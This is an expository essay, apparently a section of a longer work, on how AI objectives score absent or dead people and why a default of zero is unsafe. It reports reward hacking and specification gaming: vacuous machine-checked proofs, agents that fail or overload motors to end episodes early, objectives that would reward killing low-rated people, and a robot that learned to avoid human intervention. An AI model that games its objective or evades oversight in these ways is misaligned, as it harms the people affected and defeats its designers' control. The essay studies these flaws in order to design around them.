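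Bacchiani also ran a test that resembles adding an existence clause. One group of agents had a rule that required visiting the first square, and another had a rule that forbade it. The agents learned to follow their rule in all 50 runs of each group. A clause that requires the triggering condition can therefore work as intended, at least in a grid this simple.

Bacchiani also proved that a policy certain to satisfy a strict rule is optimal for any weaker rule that the strict one implies, so comparing optimizers trained on the two rules can mislead. "Alice lives, and no decade falls below 5" implies "if Alice lives, no decade falls below 5", and Early death satisfies both. Someone who trained one optimizer on each rule and saw both choose Early death couldn't conclude that the existence clause had no effect. If the optimizer trained on the weaker rule chose Never born instead, that might only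 reflect how it broke a tie.

Language models have also produced vacuous solutions in more complex work. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues had agents write database software together with machine-checked proofs that it met a specification. Their full system, which included an automatic audit for trivial solutions, produced genuine proofs in 20 of 21 runs. Without the audit, 7 runs produced genuine proofs, 9 left gaps or unproved assumptions, and 5 produced vacuous proofs. In one vacuous case, the check that decided whether to allow a database write always refused, so the theorem about the database's behaviour was trivially true. Similarly, a guardian can guarantee that no child is ever hurt in a house by never letting a child in.

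None of these experiments gave an optimizer a rule about a person. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) comes closer in subject, but it tested moral judgments rather than plans. It found that most of the language models tested strongly reject harming some people to benefit others. That is mildly reassuring about how such a model would answer if asked whether to kill Alice at thirty, but it is not evidence about a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan under a badly worded rule.

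People who write formal specifications make corresponding mistakes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked about 10,000 problems written for Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so a solver could prove the conclusion without doing the intended mathematics. Lean would accept the proof because it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement.

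*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for this that an author could adapt. The checker replaces the conclusion of a theorem with a meaningless placeholder and tries the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion. For Alice, we could replace "no decade falls below 5" with "no decade falls below 1,000" and see which outcomes still pass. Under the conditional rule, Never born still passes, so its original pass was vacuous. Early death now fails, so the test doesn't flag it. Its original pass depended on the three decades Alice lived, which were above the floor of 5. To find the problem with Early death, the author would have to test each of the five decades separately, including the two in which Alice is dead.

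## Whether zero is a safe default

Reinforcement learning also uses a zero rule. When a learning program's run ends, standard software counts everything after the end as worth zero, and researchers have measured what happens when zero fits badly with the rest of the scale. In this work, only the program's run ends, perhaps because a simulated robot falls over, and nobody's welfare depends on it. The results bear on Alice only because an evaluator who adds up the value of her decades and enters zero for those in which she does not exist is doing the same arithmetic.

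### Rewards, returns and endings

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps and receives a numerical reward after each one. Its return is the sum of its rewards from some point on. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying the reward *k* steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. Training pushes the agent towards the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected return.

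Researchers can use one formula for runs that end and runs that could go on forever by treating a finished run as having entered an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where the reward is zero at every step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many algorithms implicitly set this reward to zero.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left, earns 1 at each, and can stop now. Ignoring discounting, continuing earns 10 and stopping earns 0. The designer then subtracts 2 from every reward, thinking that only the differences between rewards matter. Continuing now earns −1 per step, or −10 in total, while stopping still earns 0 and is therefore the better choice.

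Subtracting *c* from every reward lowers the return of an *n*-step run by *cn*. If *c* is 2, two ten-step runs both lose 20 and keep their order, so a designer who compared only runs of equal length would not notice that runs of different lengths can change order. Subtracting 2 in the absorbing state as well fixes this. Stopping then earns −20 over the ten steps, and continuing is 10 ahead, as it was before the subtraction.

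Discounting doesn't remove the problem. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can safely add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along the run, except at its two ends. Subtracting a constant *c* from every reward has this form if Φ is *c*/(1 − γ) everywhere. With γ at 0.99, subtracting 2 is the same as giving every state a potential of 200.

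For runs that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that whatever is left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. The usual way to meet it is to give absorbing states a potential of zero. A constant potential of 200 breaks that convention and leaves 200γᵀ at the end of a run of T steps. This amount is larger the sooner the run ends, so it rewards stopping early.

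In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, Kobayashi (2023) tested how shifting the rewards affects learning when the ending is always valued at zero. Agents had to balance a simulated double pendulum, with rewards that are normally positive and at most 10. Some agents trained on the normal rewards and others on the same rewards minus 10. After 2,000 episodes, the average score over 12 random seeds was 8,662.3 with the normal rewards and 35.5 with the shifted ones. With a different learning algorithm, the scores were 5,500.9 and 35.6. The agents with shifted rewards kept repeating the same failure, because failing was the quickest way to stop losing points.

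Kobayashi remarks, citing the 1999 result, that an offset should not change the best policy. But the extra condition for endings fails here, so the offset did change the best policy, and falling over was a good plan under the shifted rewards.

The same thing happened with a physical robot learning to swing from a bar. Its rewards were all negative, and a trial ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the ending was valued at zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. It learned to swing properly after Kobayashi deliberately set the value of the ending too low. That method also raised the shifted pendulum score from 35.5 to 8,132.1.

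### Missing probability as death

A default of zero can be present even when nobody has written it down. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found one in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it.

AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. It might give 0.5 to one observation and 0.4 to another, leaving 0.1 unassigned. This happens because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Martin and colleagues proposed interpreting the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will make no more observations and take no more actions.

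They then proved that this is equivalent to a death state with a reward of 0:

1. Take any environment with missing probability, and build a twin of it.
2. In the twin, assign the missing probability to a special "death" observation that repeats forever and pays 0.
3. The value of a policy is a sum of future rewards, each weighted by its discount and its probability. In the original environment, the missing branch has no terms in the sum. In the twin, it has terms, but each is a probability times 0.
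4. So every policy has the same value in both, and an agent that maximizes value behaves the same way in both.

AIXI values death at 0 because there is nothing to add up, just as a program totalling Alice's decades returns 0 for Never born.

The consequences depend on the range of the rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can take an action that leads to certain death, which therefore has a value of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids death whenever some other action has a positive value. If every reward is negative, every way of surviving has a value below 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever there is one. Shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, though earning exactly 0 forever would be equally good. Such a shift makes no difference to an agent whose probabilities always add up to 1.

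Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, since an agent given them would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They conceded that a suicidal agent is dangerous too, and warned that computable agents might behave differently from their ideal ones. Kobayashi's pendulum agents, however, behaved much as the theorem predicts.

An agent can't correct the zero from experience, because it collects no data after its own end. It also can't learn how likely that end is, because all its observations come from times it survived. Martin and colleagues proved that if AIXI survives in a risky environment, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes shrinks towards zero.

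Nine years later, Hutter reconsidered the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They think it is just as natural to read it as ignorance. A hypothesis has stopped predicting, and the agent doesn't know what comes next. (The death reading is still in use, for example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).)

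An agent that interprets the gap as ignorance needs some way to score a future it can't predict. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule under which the agent assumes the worst continuation the possible rewards allow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the rule produces the same values as before. With other rewards, the two interpretations can give different values.

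The example is a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3 if the ending counts as zero. The ignorance reading instead counts the ending as the worst possible continuation. That continuation gives 1 per step, since 0 is not a possible reward here, so the risky policy has a value of 4/3. The table also shows what happens if we subtract 2 from both rewards.

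| Policy | Ending pays 0 | Ending pays 0, rewards minus 2 | Ending pays the lowest reward | Ending pays the lowest reward, rewards minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 | −2/3 |

The shift reverses the order of the two policies if the ending has a reward of 0, but not if it has the lowest possible reward, because the lowest reward shifts with the others. I find this the most useful result in the paper for anyone choosing a default, although the paper doesn't develop it. It doesn't show that the lowest reward is the right value for an ending, and Wyeth and Hutter themselves say that ignorance doesn't justify pessimism. The corresponding rule for Alice would give Never born the same value as the worst possible life.

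### Survival bias and termination bias

Much of the experimental evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations by an expert. A popular method from 2016, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second program, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent's reward depends on D, so the agent gets more reward by acting like the expert.

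The two main formulas for that reward were −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log(D), which is always negative. Both left the ending at zero, so the positive formula favoured long runs whatever the expert had done (survival bias), and the negative one favoured short runs (termination bias).

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated survival bias with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the run ends. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before reaching the goal. With an ideal discriminator and the positive formula, the reward is about 0.3 for moving from 1 to 2, about 0.477 for reaching the goal, and almost nothing for going back, because the expert never does it. With γ at 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the detour, so the agent gets more reward by taking the detour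 than by copying the expert.

They also tried the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for every action. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, because a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay upright.

The same formula did badly on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push it next to another one, and with 600 human demonstrations the agent failed completely. Kostrikov and colleagues then added an absorbing state to the end of each finished expert and agent run, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. With γ at 0.99, a reward of *r* at every step in the absorbing state adds 99*r* to the return of the final action, so even a small learned reward has a large effect.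 With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests that isolate the two biases. The agent can alternate between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state that ends the run. Every step pays +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so the agent should stay in the first and leave in the second. They trained each program for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. A third implementation had the opposite bias. All three were versions of the same published algorithm, and anyone who ran only one test would have thought some of them worked perfectly.

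In a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed the value of the repair. They trained more than 500,000 agents and found that an explicit absorbing state was crucial when runs varied in length. The positive formula did much better than the others on tasks where longer runs were better, but adding the absorbing state removed that advantage.

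But a single learned value can't distinguish good endings from bad ones. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes a test in a room with four doors. Opening any door ends the run, but only the red door counts as success. The paper's version of the learned absorbing state succeeded in 26% of runs, about what an agent would get by opening doors at random. A reward formula that can be positive or negative succeeded in 97%. The test used only three random seeds, but the gap is large and the explanation is convincing. All four doors lead to the same absorbing state, so the value an agent learns for that state gives it no reason to choose the red door over the others.

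### Current practice

Zero is still the usual default in software libraries, according to Kobayashi, but researchers who know about the problem deal with it in several ways.

- **Keep every run the same length.** By default, imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, refuses to train GAIL and similar methods on runs of varying length. Its documentation warns that a learned absorbing reward removes the bias but not the hint that an ending gives about the task. In some common tests, an agent can succeed by learning only whether rewards should be positive or negative.
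- **Use the bias on purpose.** Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, describe shifting a learned reward until it is always negative, so that a robot finishes its task instead of lingering. This is reasonable in their experiments because success is what triggers the absorbing state.
- **Choose the value of the ending.** *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends treating it as a setting to adjust, lower when rewards are positive and higher when they are negative. *RVI-SAC* (2024) charges a cost for each fall and tunes that cost to keep falls near a target rate.
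- **Learn the value.** *LS-IQ* (2023) extends this approach to another family of imitation methods, and *RAPID* (2025) applies it to drones.
- **Treat the ending as an interruption.** In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could stop a robot that was making a mistake. Ending the run there, with no penalty at all, taught the robot to avoid being stopped at any cost, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to credit the robot with the estimated value of the run it would have had if it had continued.

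Each of these methods either requires someone to decide what an ending is worth or removes early endings from the problem. None relies on zero being neutral regardless of the other rewards.

### Shifting Alice's scale

Suppose someone subtracts 10 from the score of every decade that Alice lives, perhaps so that a perfect decade scores zero. The score of Full life falls from 30 to −20. If Never born still scores zero, it now ranks first.

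| Outcome | Original total | Minus 10 for each decade lived | Minus 10 for all five decades, blanks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | 30 | −20 | −20 |
| Early death | 24 | −6 | −26 |
| Hard life | 5 | −45 | −45 |
| Miserable life | −10 | −60 | −60 |
| Never born | 0 | 0 | −50 |

The last column subtracts 50 from every outcome, so it restores the original order. The middle column also ranks Early death above Full life, so leaving the blanks unshifted endangers Alice after she is born too.

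Smaller shifts can also produce the wrong ranking. If we subtract *c* from each decade Alice lives, Full life scores 30 − 5*c*, Early death 24 − 3*c* and Never born 0. Full life comes first only while *c* is below 3. Early death comes first between 3 and 8, as it did when a designer misplaced the zero at 4. Above 8, Never born comes first. Adding 3 to each decade causes the opposite mistake. Miserable life then totals 5, so a planner would create a miserable Alice rather than no Alice.

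An author can check whether zero is a safe default by adding the same constant to every scored decade and seeing whether the ranking changes. If it does, the value of the blanks depends on where zero is set, and the author needs a reason for setting it there. Multiplying every score by the same positive number is harmless because zero stays where it is.

The analogy with reinforcement learning holds for all of this arithmetic, but the zero on a reward scale is usually chosen for convenience, while the zero on a welfare scale can mark a life exactly as good for Alice as never existing. In that case zero is the right entry for Never born, and anyone who moves the scale has to move the entry too. The experiments count against leaving zero in place by default, but not against leaving it there for a reason. They also can't help an anti-comparativist, who would say that the last column preserves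 a comparison that nobody should have made for Alice's sake.

An absorbing state also comes after a run has begun, so it is more like the blank decades in Early death than like Never born, where nothing has begun. None of these experiments has an agent that chooses whether its own run starts.

Alice's guardian is someone else, and can go on acting after she dies or if she never lives. The safest current practice for robots is to keep all runs the same length. Giving the guardian a run of exactly fifty years would remove any incentive to prolong or shorten its own run, but it would still need a score for each decade in which Alice is absent.

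In medicine, an agent's episode can be closely tied to a patient's treatment. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) warns that giving a reward at every step instead of at the end of an episode would normally make the agent prefer longer episodes. The researchers could still give a reward for ventilator-free days at every step, because that reward falls to zero as an episode approaches its maximum length. A reward based on mortality does not fall this way, and they judged it unsuitable for this use.

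The value of absence would be harder to learn from examples in Alice's case than in a robot arm's. The arm's demonstrations include endings, so the discriminator has data on when an expert finishes. A guardian's records of looking after Alice contain no example of Never born. Records of couples who decided against having children would contain such outcomes, but those couples had their own money, health and plans to consider, so their choices wouldn't reveal what absence is worth for the sake of the child. And if the records gave every blank decade the same value, a guardian who learned from them would have the same trouble as the agent with four doors, because it could not tell a child who was never conceived from a woman killed at thirty.

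## Whether a fixed list of people solves the problem

A designer can avoid part of this difficulty by listing, before the optimizer starts, everyone whose welfare counts. If everyone on the list is alive at that point, no plan can make it true that one of them never lived, so the optimizer never has to score Never born for any of them. It still has to score the years after a listed person dies, and the designer has to decide what happens when someone new is born.

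### Hibbard's list

Hibbard worked out an objective of this kind in detail in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first posted in 2014). The book predates today's language models, and he acknowledged that nobody could solve its equations exactly, even with all the computing power the universe allows. But he gave explicit rules for how to treat people who have died and explained why he chose them.

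The design has two stages. The first program only watches people and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person. It doesn't act, so it can't do damage while still learning what people value. The second program then chooses actions by predicting which futures they lead to and scoring those futures.

The scores come from a list of people, which the designers compile when the second program starts. The program scores a possible future in three steps:

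1. It shows the future to a simulated version of each listed person, who can explore it by sight and sound.
2. Each simulated person rates the future from 0 to 1. Parents or guardians answer for young children.
3. The program averages the ratings.

Hibbard compared the limits of 0 and 1 to the principle of one person, one vote, because they stop anyone from swaying the average by giving enormous numbers.

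In his first version of the equations, people as they would be in each future rated that future. He saw that the program could then do well by altering people, for instance with brain surgery that left them pleased with everything. He therefore changed the equations so that people as they are now rate each future.

Listed people therefore judge futures that may not contain them. Suppose Alice is thirty and on the list. Her simulated self can rate a world in which she has been dead for twenty years like any other. She might give Full life 0.9 and Early death 0.3, perhaps because in Early death a friend has finished her novel and her brother is doing well. The design doesn't require the second number to be 0. The rating comes from a standpoint fixed in advance, as the guardian angel's ranking can, but it reflects Alice's own values and not only her welfare. Hibbard stated that the ratings are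 subjective and that people may base them on altruism as well as self-interest.

### Why the dead stay on the list

Hibbard expected human values to change, and asked whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His program therefore periodically learns a new model and reads people's values again. Some of the people on the list may have died by then. Under his rule, anyone who is dead at the time from which the program reads values contributes 0, whichever future it is rating.

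People who die should stay on the list with a value of 0, because removing them could reward a program for killing them. Suppose two people on the list rate the future 0.9 and 0.2, for an average of 0.55. If the second person dies and is removed, the average rises to 0.9, so a program that chooses actions to raise the average could do so by killing whoever rates the future lowest. If the second person stays on the list at 0, the average falls to 0.45.

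Removing a person from an average has the same effect as giving her the average rating of everyone else. A designer who removes the dead therefore effectively gives them the average rating of the living, which for unhappy people is higher than the rating they gave while alive.

The 0 protects people here because it is the lowest possible rating. If we rescale the ratings to run from −1 to 1, the same two people give 0.8 and −0.6, and the average is 0.1. Entering 0 for the second person after her death would now raise the average to 0.4. To keep the protection, we would have to enter −1, which lowers the average to −0.1. Hibbard's rule resembles the pessimistic rule that Wyeth and Hutter studied, which gives an ending the lowest available reward.

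*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates human welfare by multiplying the utility of consumption at each moment by the probability that humanity has survived until then. Moments after extinction therefore add 0, which is the lowest possible value only if utility can never be negative.

Hibbard's choice of the lowest rating is bad for a person facing years of agony. While she is alive, she can give a high rating to a future in which she dies soon. But if the program judges that future by values it will read after her death, she contributes 0 to its score, as if she had thought it the worst possible future.

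Once Alice has died, the program makes the same choices whether she is off the list or on it with a value of 0. Either way, she adds the same amount to every future, so she doesn't affect how they rank. In Early death, the program might have a reason to help finish her novel while she is alive and rates a future with the finished book highly. It would lose that reason when it next read people's values after her death, unless someone still living cared about the book.

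The choice between the two rules matters only while she is alive and the program can foresee her death. Hibbard considered using this fact by keeping everyone on the list during planning and removing people only after they had died. He agreed that this would not lead the program to kill anyone. But the program would then maximize one objective while its design replaced that objective with another, and he warned elsewhere in the book that such a program might try to prevent the replacement. Keeping the dead on the list at 0 avoids that conflict.

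### Judging by the worst-off person

A future with a great deal of misery can still have a high average rating, so Hibbard also looked at a rule inspired by the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least well-off most. This rule scores a future by the lowest rating that anyone on the list gives it.

The rule goes wrong if the person who gives the lowest rating is going to die. Suppose again that the ratings are 0.9 and 0.2. If the second person counts as 0.2 or less after her death, the score can never rise above that number, whatever the program does for the first person. Keeping her last rating limits the score to 0.2, and counting her as 0 holds it at 0. But if she comes off the list, or counts as any number above 0.2, the score rises when she dies, so the program has a reason to kill her. A living person who rates every future 0 also holds the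 score at 0.

An average doesn't have this problem, because raising the first person's rating from 0.9 to 1 raises the average no matter how low the dead person's entry is.

Hibbard's compromise still averages over the list, but first passes each rating through a curve that rises more steeply for low ratings than for high ones. He didn't specify the exact curve, but f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 meets his conditions. With it, raising a person's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to her contribution, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.055. The program therefore gives priority to unhappy people without ignoring everyone else.

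The table compares these rules, along with a simple sum. The last column shows what would happen if the list could grow and the program created a third person who rated the future 1.

| Rule | Both alive, at 0.9 and 0.2 | Second dies and comes off the list | Second dies and counts as 0 | Both alive, and a third joins at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Lowest rating | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
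| Average after the curve | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.10 |

Even with the curve, taking the second person off the list after she dies still looks like a large improvement, while counting her as 0 looks like a loss. With a sum, the two treatments give the same result, because leaving a number out is the same as adding 0.

### People who are not on the list

The last column shows why Hibbard fixed the list at the start. If newcomers counted, the program could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. It would also have a reason to prevent the birth of anyone likely to give a below-average rating.

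The fixed list removes both incentives, but it leaves out Alice if the program starts before she is conceived. The program then ranks her five outcomes by the preferences of her parents and everyone else already alive. Full life will probably come first if they want a happy daughter, and Never born may come first if they don't want a child. If nobody on the list cares either way, all five outcomes tie, and the program may bring about Miserable life.

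Everyone else fares equally well in all five outcomes, so if the listed people considered only their own welfare, their ratings would always produce that tie. Alice's welfare can break the tie only if somebody else gives it weight. Hibbard compared his design to a democracy and acknowledged that trusting the majority is risky, since slavery lasted for decades under the American constitution. An unborn person has even less influence than an outvoted minority, because nobody asks for her rating.

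He did not want the list to stay the same forever, though his equations never change it. He suggested the people on the list could decide by consensus who should be on the next one, which might include "new beings created by novel means". Alice could then join after her birth, and the rule about the dead would protect her from then on.

But if the program can foresee the next list, it may again have reasons to influence who is born. It could avoid this by judging each plan only by the current list, but it would then be maximizing an objective that its design is about to replace. That same conflict led him to keep the dead on the list. He proposed a further design, in which the program models itself, to deal with such conflicts. Even if that works, someone still has to decide what the current list implies about a child who is not on it.

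### Power instead of welfare

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also starts from a fixed set of people. Its AI tries to keep them able to achieve a wide range of things they might want, rather than to find out what they actually want.

They measure a person's power in bits. Someone who can pick any one of *k* goals and be certain of achieving it has log₂ *k* bits, so two goals give 1 bit and eight goals give 3 bits. If I₁, I₂ and so on are the powers of the *N* people in the set, their aggregate power is

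P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξI_N))

The parameter ξ is above zero and controls how strongly the formula favours the people with the least power.

Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 3 bits and 1 bit. Their terms are 1/8 and 1/2, which sum to 0.625, so the aggregate is 0.68. If the second person dies and we drop her from the set, only the 1/8 remains and the aggregate rises to 3. If we keep her in the set at 0 bits, her term is 1, the terms sum to 1.125, and the aggregate falls to −0.17.

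The jump follows from one of the axioms Heitzig and Potham use to derive the formula. They require that adding an all-powerful person leave the aggregate unchanged, because they want the AI to attend to people who lack power. As a person's power grows without limit, her term shrinks to zero. Dropping someone also removes her term, so it has the same effect as making her all-powerful. An AI that could drop Alice from the set by killing her would score as well as if it had given her unlimited power.

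Adding people causes the opposite problem, because any new person with limited power adds a positive term and lowers the aggregate. If Alice joined the other two with 3 bits of her own, the aggregate would fall from 0.68 to 0.42. So if the set could grow, the AI would have a reason to prevent every birth, however much power the child would have had. Fixing the set removes that reason, but as with Hibbard's list, it also means a child outside the set doesn't count.

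If a person stays in the set after her death, her power is 0 bits only in some models. Heitzig and Potham require the possible goals to cover every state of the world, so each person always counts as having achieved at least one, and her power can't fall below 0. If the world stays as it is after she dies, her power is exactly 0. But the formula also counts goals that come about without her help. Suppose Alice is dead and the world is about to move to one further state, which matches a goal she could have had. With a discount of 0.9 for the delay, and the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend for unreliable goals, her power is log₂(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.86 bits. A designer who wants the dead to count as 0 would have to add a separate rule.

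With that rule in place, the formula can protect people strongly. When ξ is 1, no gain to one other person who started at 1 bit can offset one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. The protection weakens as more people gain. If a million people each started at 1 bit, ξ would have to be about 20 to prevent their gains from offsetting that fall.

The AI also has to combine power over time. In effect, it adds up a penalty for every future moment, and the penalty is larger when the aggregate is lower. Every moment adds to the total, so a run that ends early has fewer penalties. Kobayashi's robot learned to overload its motors for a similar reason.

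Suppose the two people would otherwise live through ten more moments. If we ignore discounting and set the remaining parameters to 1, each moment adds a penalty of 0.625, for a total of 6.25. Now suppose that both die immediately. If the run ends after one moment with both at 0 bits, the total is only 2, so their deaths look like an improvement. If the run continues for all ten moments with both at 0 bits, the total is 20, and their deaths look much worse than survival. The designer therefore has to keep the run going after everyone has died. Heitzig and Potham do the equivalent in their example of a robot that a person can destroy, where the state after the robot's destruction repeats forever and the person's loss of power keeps counting.

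They expect population ethics and the question of who counts as human to become problems when people apply such an objective on a very large scale. They leave both unresolved.

### Harm needs a number too

Perhaps the designer could avoid scoring absence by telling the AI not to harm anyone. Two groups of researchers have defined harm mathematically for this sort of purpose, but both definitions assume that every outcome already has a utility.

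In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is how much higher her utility would have been under the default, or 0 if it would not have been higher. When the alternative is uncertain, they take an average weighted by probability.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Although 80% of patients survive under either treatment, doctors prefer the first. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the first treatment causes no harm, while the second causes a harm of 0.1, because 10% of patients die who would have recovered untreated.

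Death has a different value in another of their examples, in which someone shoots a captive to save him from being tortured to death. They assign 2 to survival, 1 to a painless death and 0 to death by torture. Different examples can use different scales, but this shows that the value of death comes from the modeller, not from the definition.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) add a default utility, a benchmark for how well off the person should have been. An action harms her only if it leaves her below the benchmark and causes that outcome in place of a better one. They say that whoever builds the model has to justify both the utilities and the benchmark. In one example, they assume that Batman prefers being alive and that being alive is the benchmark, and conclude that a fatal heart attack harmed him even though a cannonball would have killed him a moment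 later. They also suggest that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient may be disagreeing about the benchmark.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm by taking the lower of the benchmark and the alternative's utility, then subtracting the utility of what actually happened. A negative result counts as 0. They also compare all the available options at once, and conclude that the first treatment for the disease harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%. The 16% is the 20% who still die under the first treatment, multiplied by the 80% chance that the second would have cured them. So the two groups can disagree about harm even when they agree that death is worse than recovery.

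The modeller first has to assign Never born a value for Alice. If that value is 0, the definitions give the following amounts of harm. In the column for Richens and colleagues, the default action is the one that leads to the alternative.

| What happens | Alternative | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues, benchmark 0 | Beckers and colleagues, benchmark 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never born | Full life | 30 | 0 | 30 |
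| Miserable life | Never born | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early death | Full life | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Many people would want the entries to be 0, 10 and 6, because they think that failing to conceive Alice doesn't harm her, but that creating her to be miserable does, and so does killing her at thirty. No single benchmark gives this result. Early death, at 24, counts as a harm only if the benchmark is above 24, and then Never born, at 0, counts as a greater harm.

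Beckers and colleagues let the benchmark depend on context, so a modeller could use 0 before conception and 30 afterwards. This gives the right entries, but only because the modeller has already decided that killing Alice is different from never conceiving her. An anti-comparativist would have no number for Never born and could not fill in the first two rows. A program that stored "not a number" there might still report a harm of 0, because every comparison with that value fails.

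The default action matters just as much. Richens and colleagues propose that a cautious agent subtract λ times the harm from the person's utility, and they try λ at 10 and 100 when choosing doses of an antipsychotic drug. If creating Alice leads to either Full life or Miserable life, Never born counts as 0, and λ is 10, the result depends on the default. When the default is not to conceive her, the planner creates her only if the chance of Full life is above 11/14. When the default is to conceive her, the planner creates her if that chance is above 1/34. Without the penalty for harm, the threshold is 1/4, as under the zero rule. The thresholds differ because the default action never counts as harmful, so the penalty always falls on the other choice.

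Calculating harm to a whole population also starts from a list of people. Beckers and colleagues discuss policies that give each of *n* people some probability of suffering one unit of harm. They point out that adding up these probabilities can't distinguish a policy that is certain to harm one particular person from a policy that gives everyone a 1/*n* chance of harm, though most people feel very differently about the two. A policy that affects births also changes who the *n* people are. If a planner minimizes the total and gives no entry to people who never exist, the best policy is one under which nobody new is born, since nobody new can then be harmed. If the planner does give them an entry, the modeller has to choose its value.
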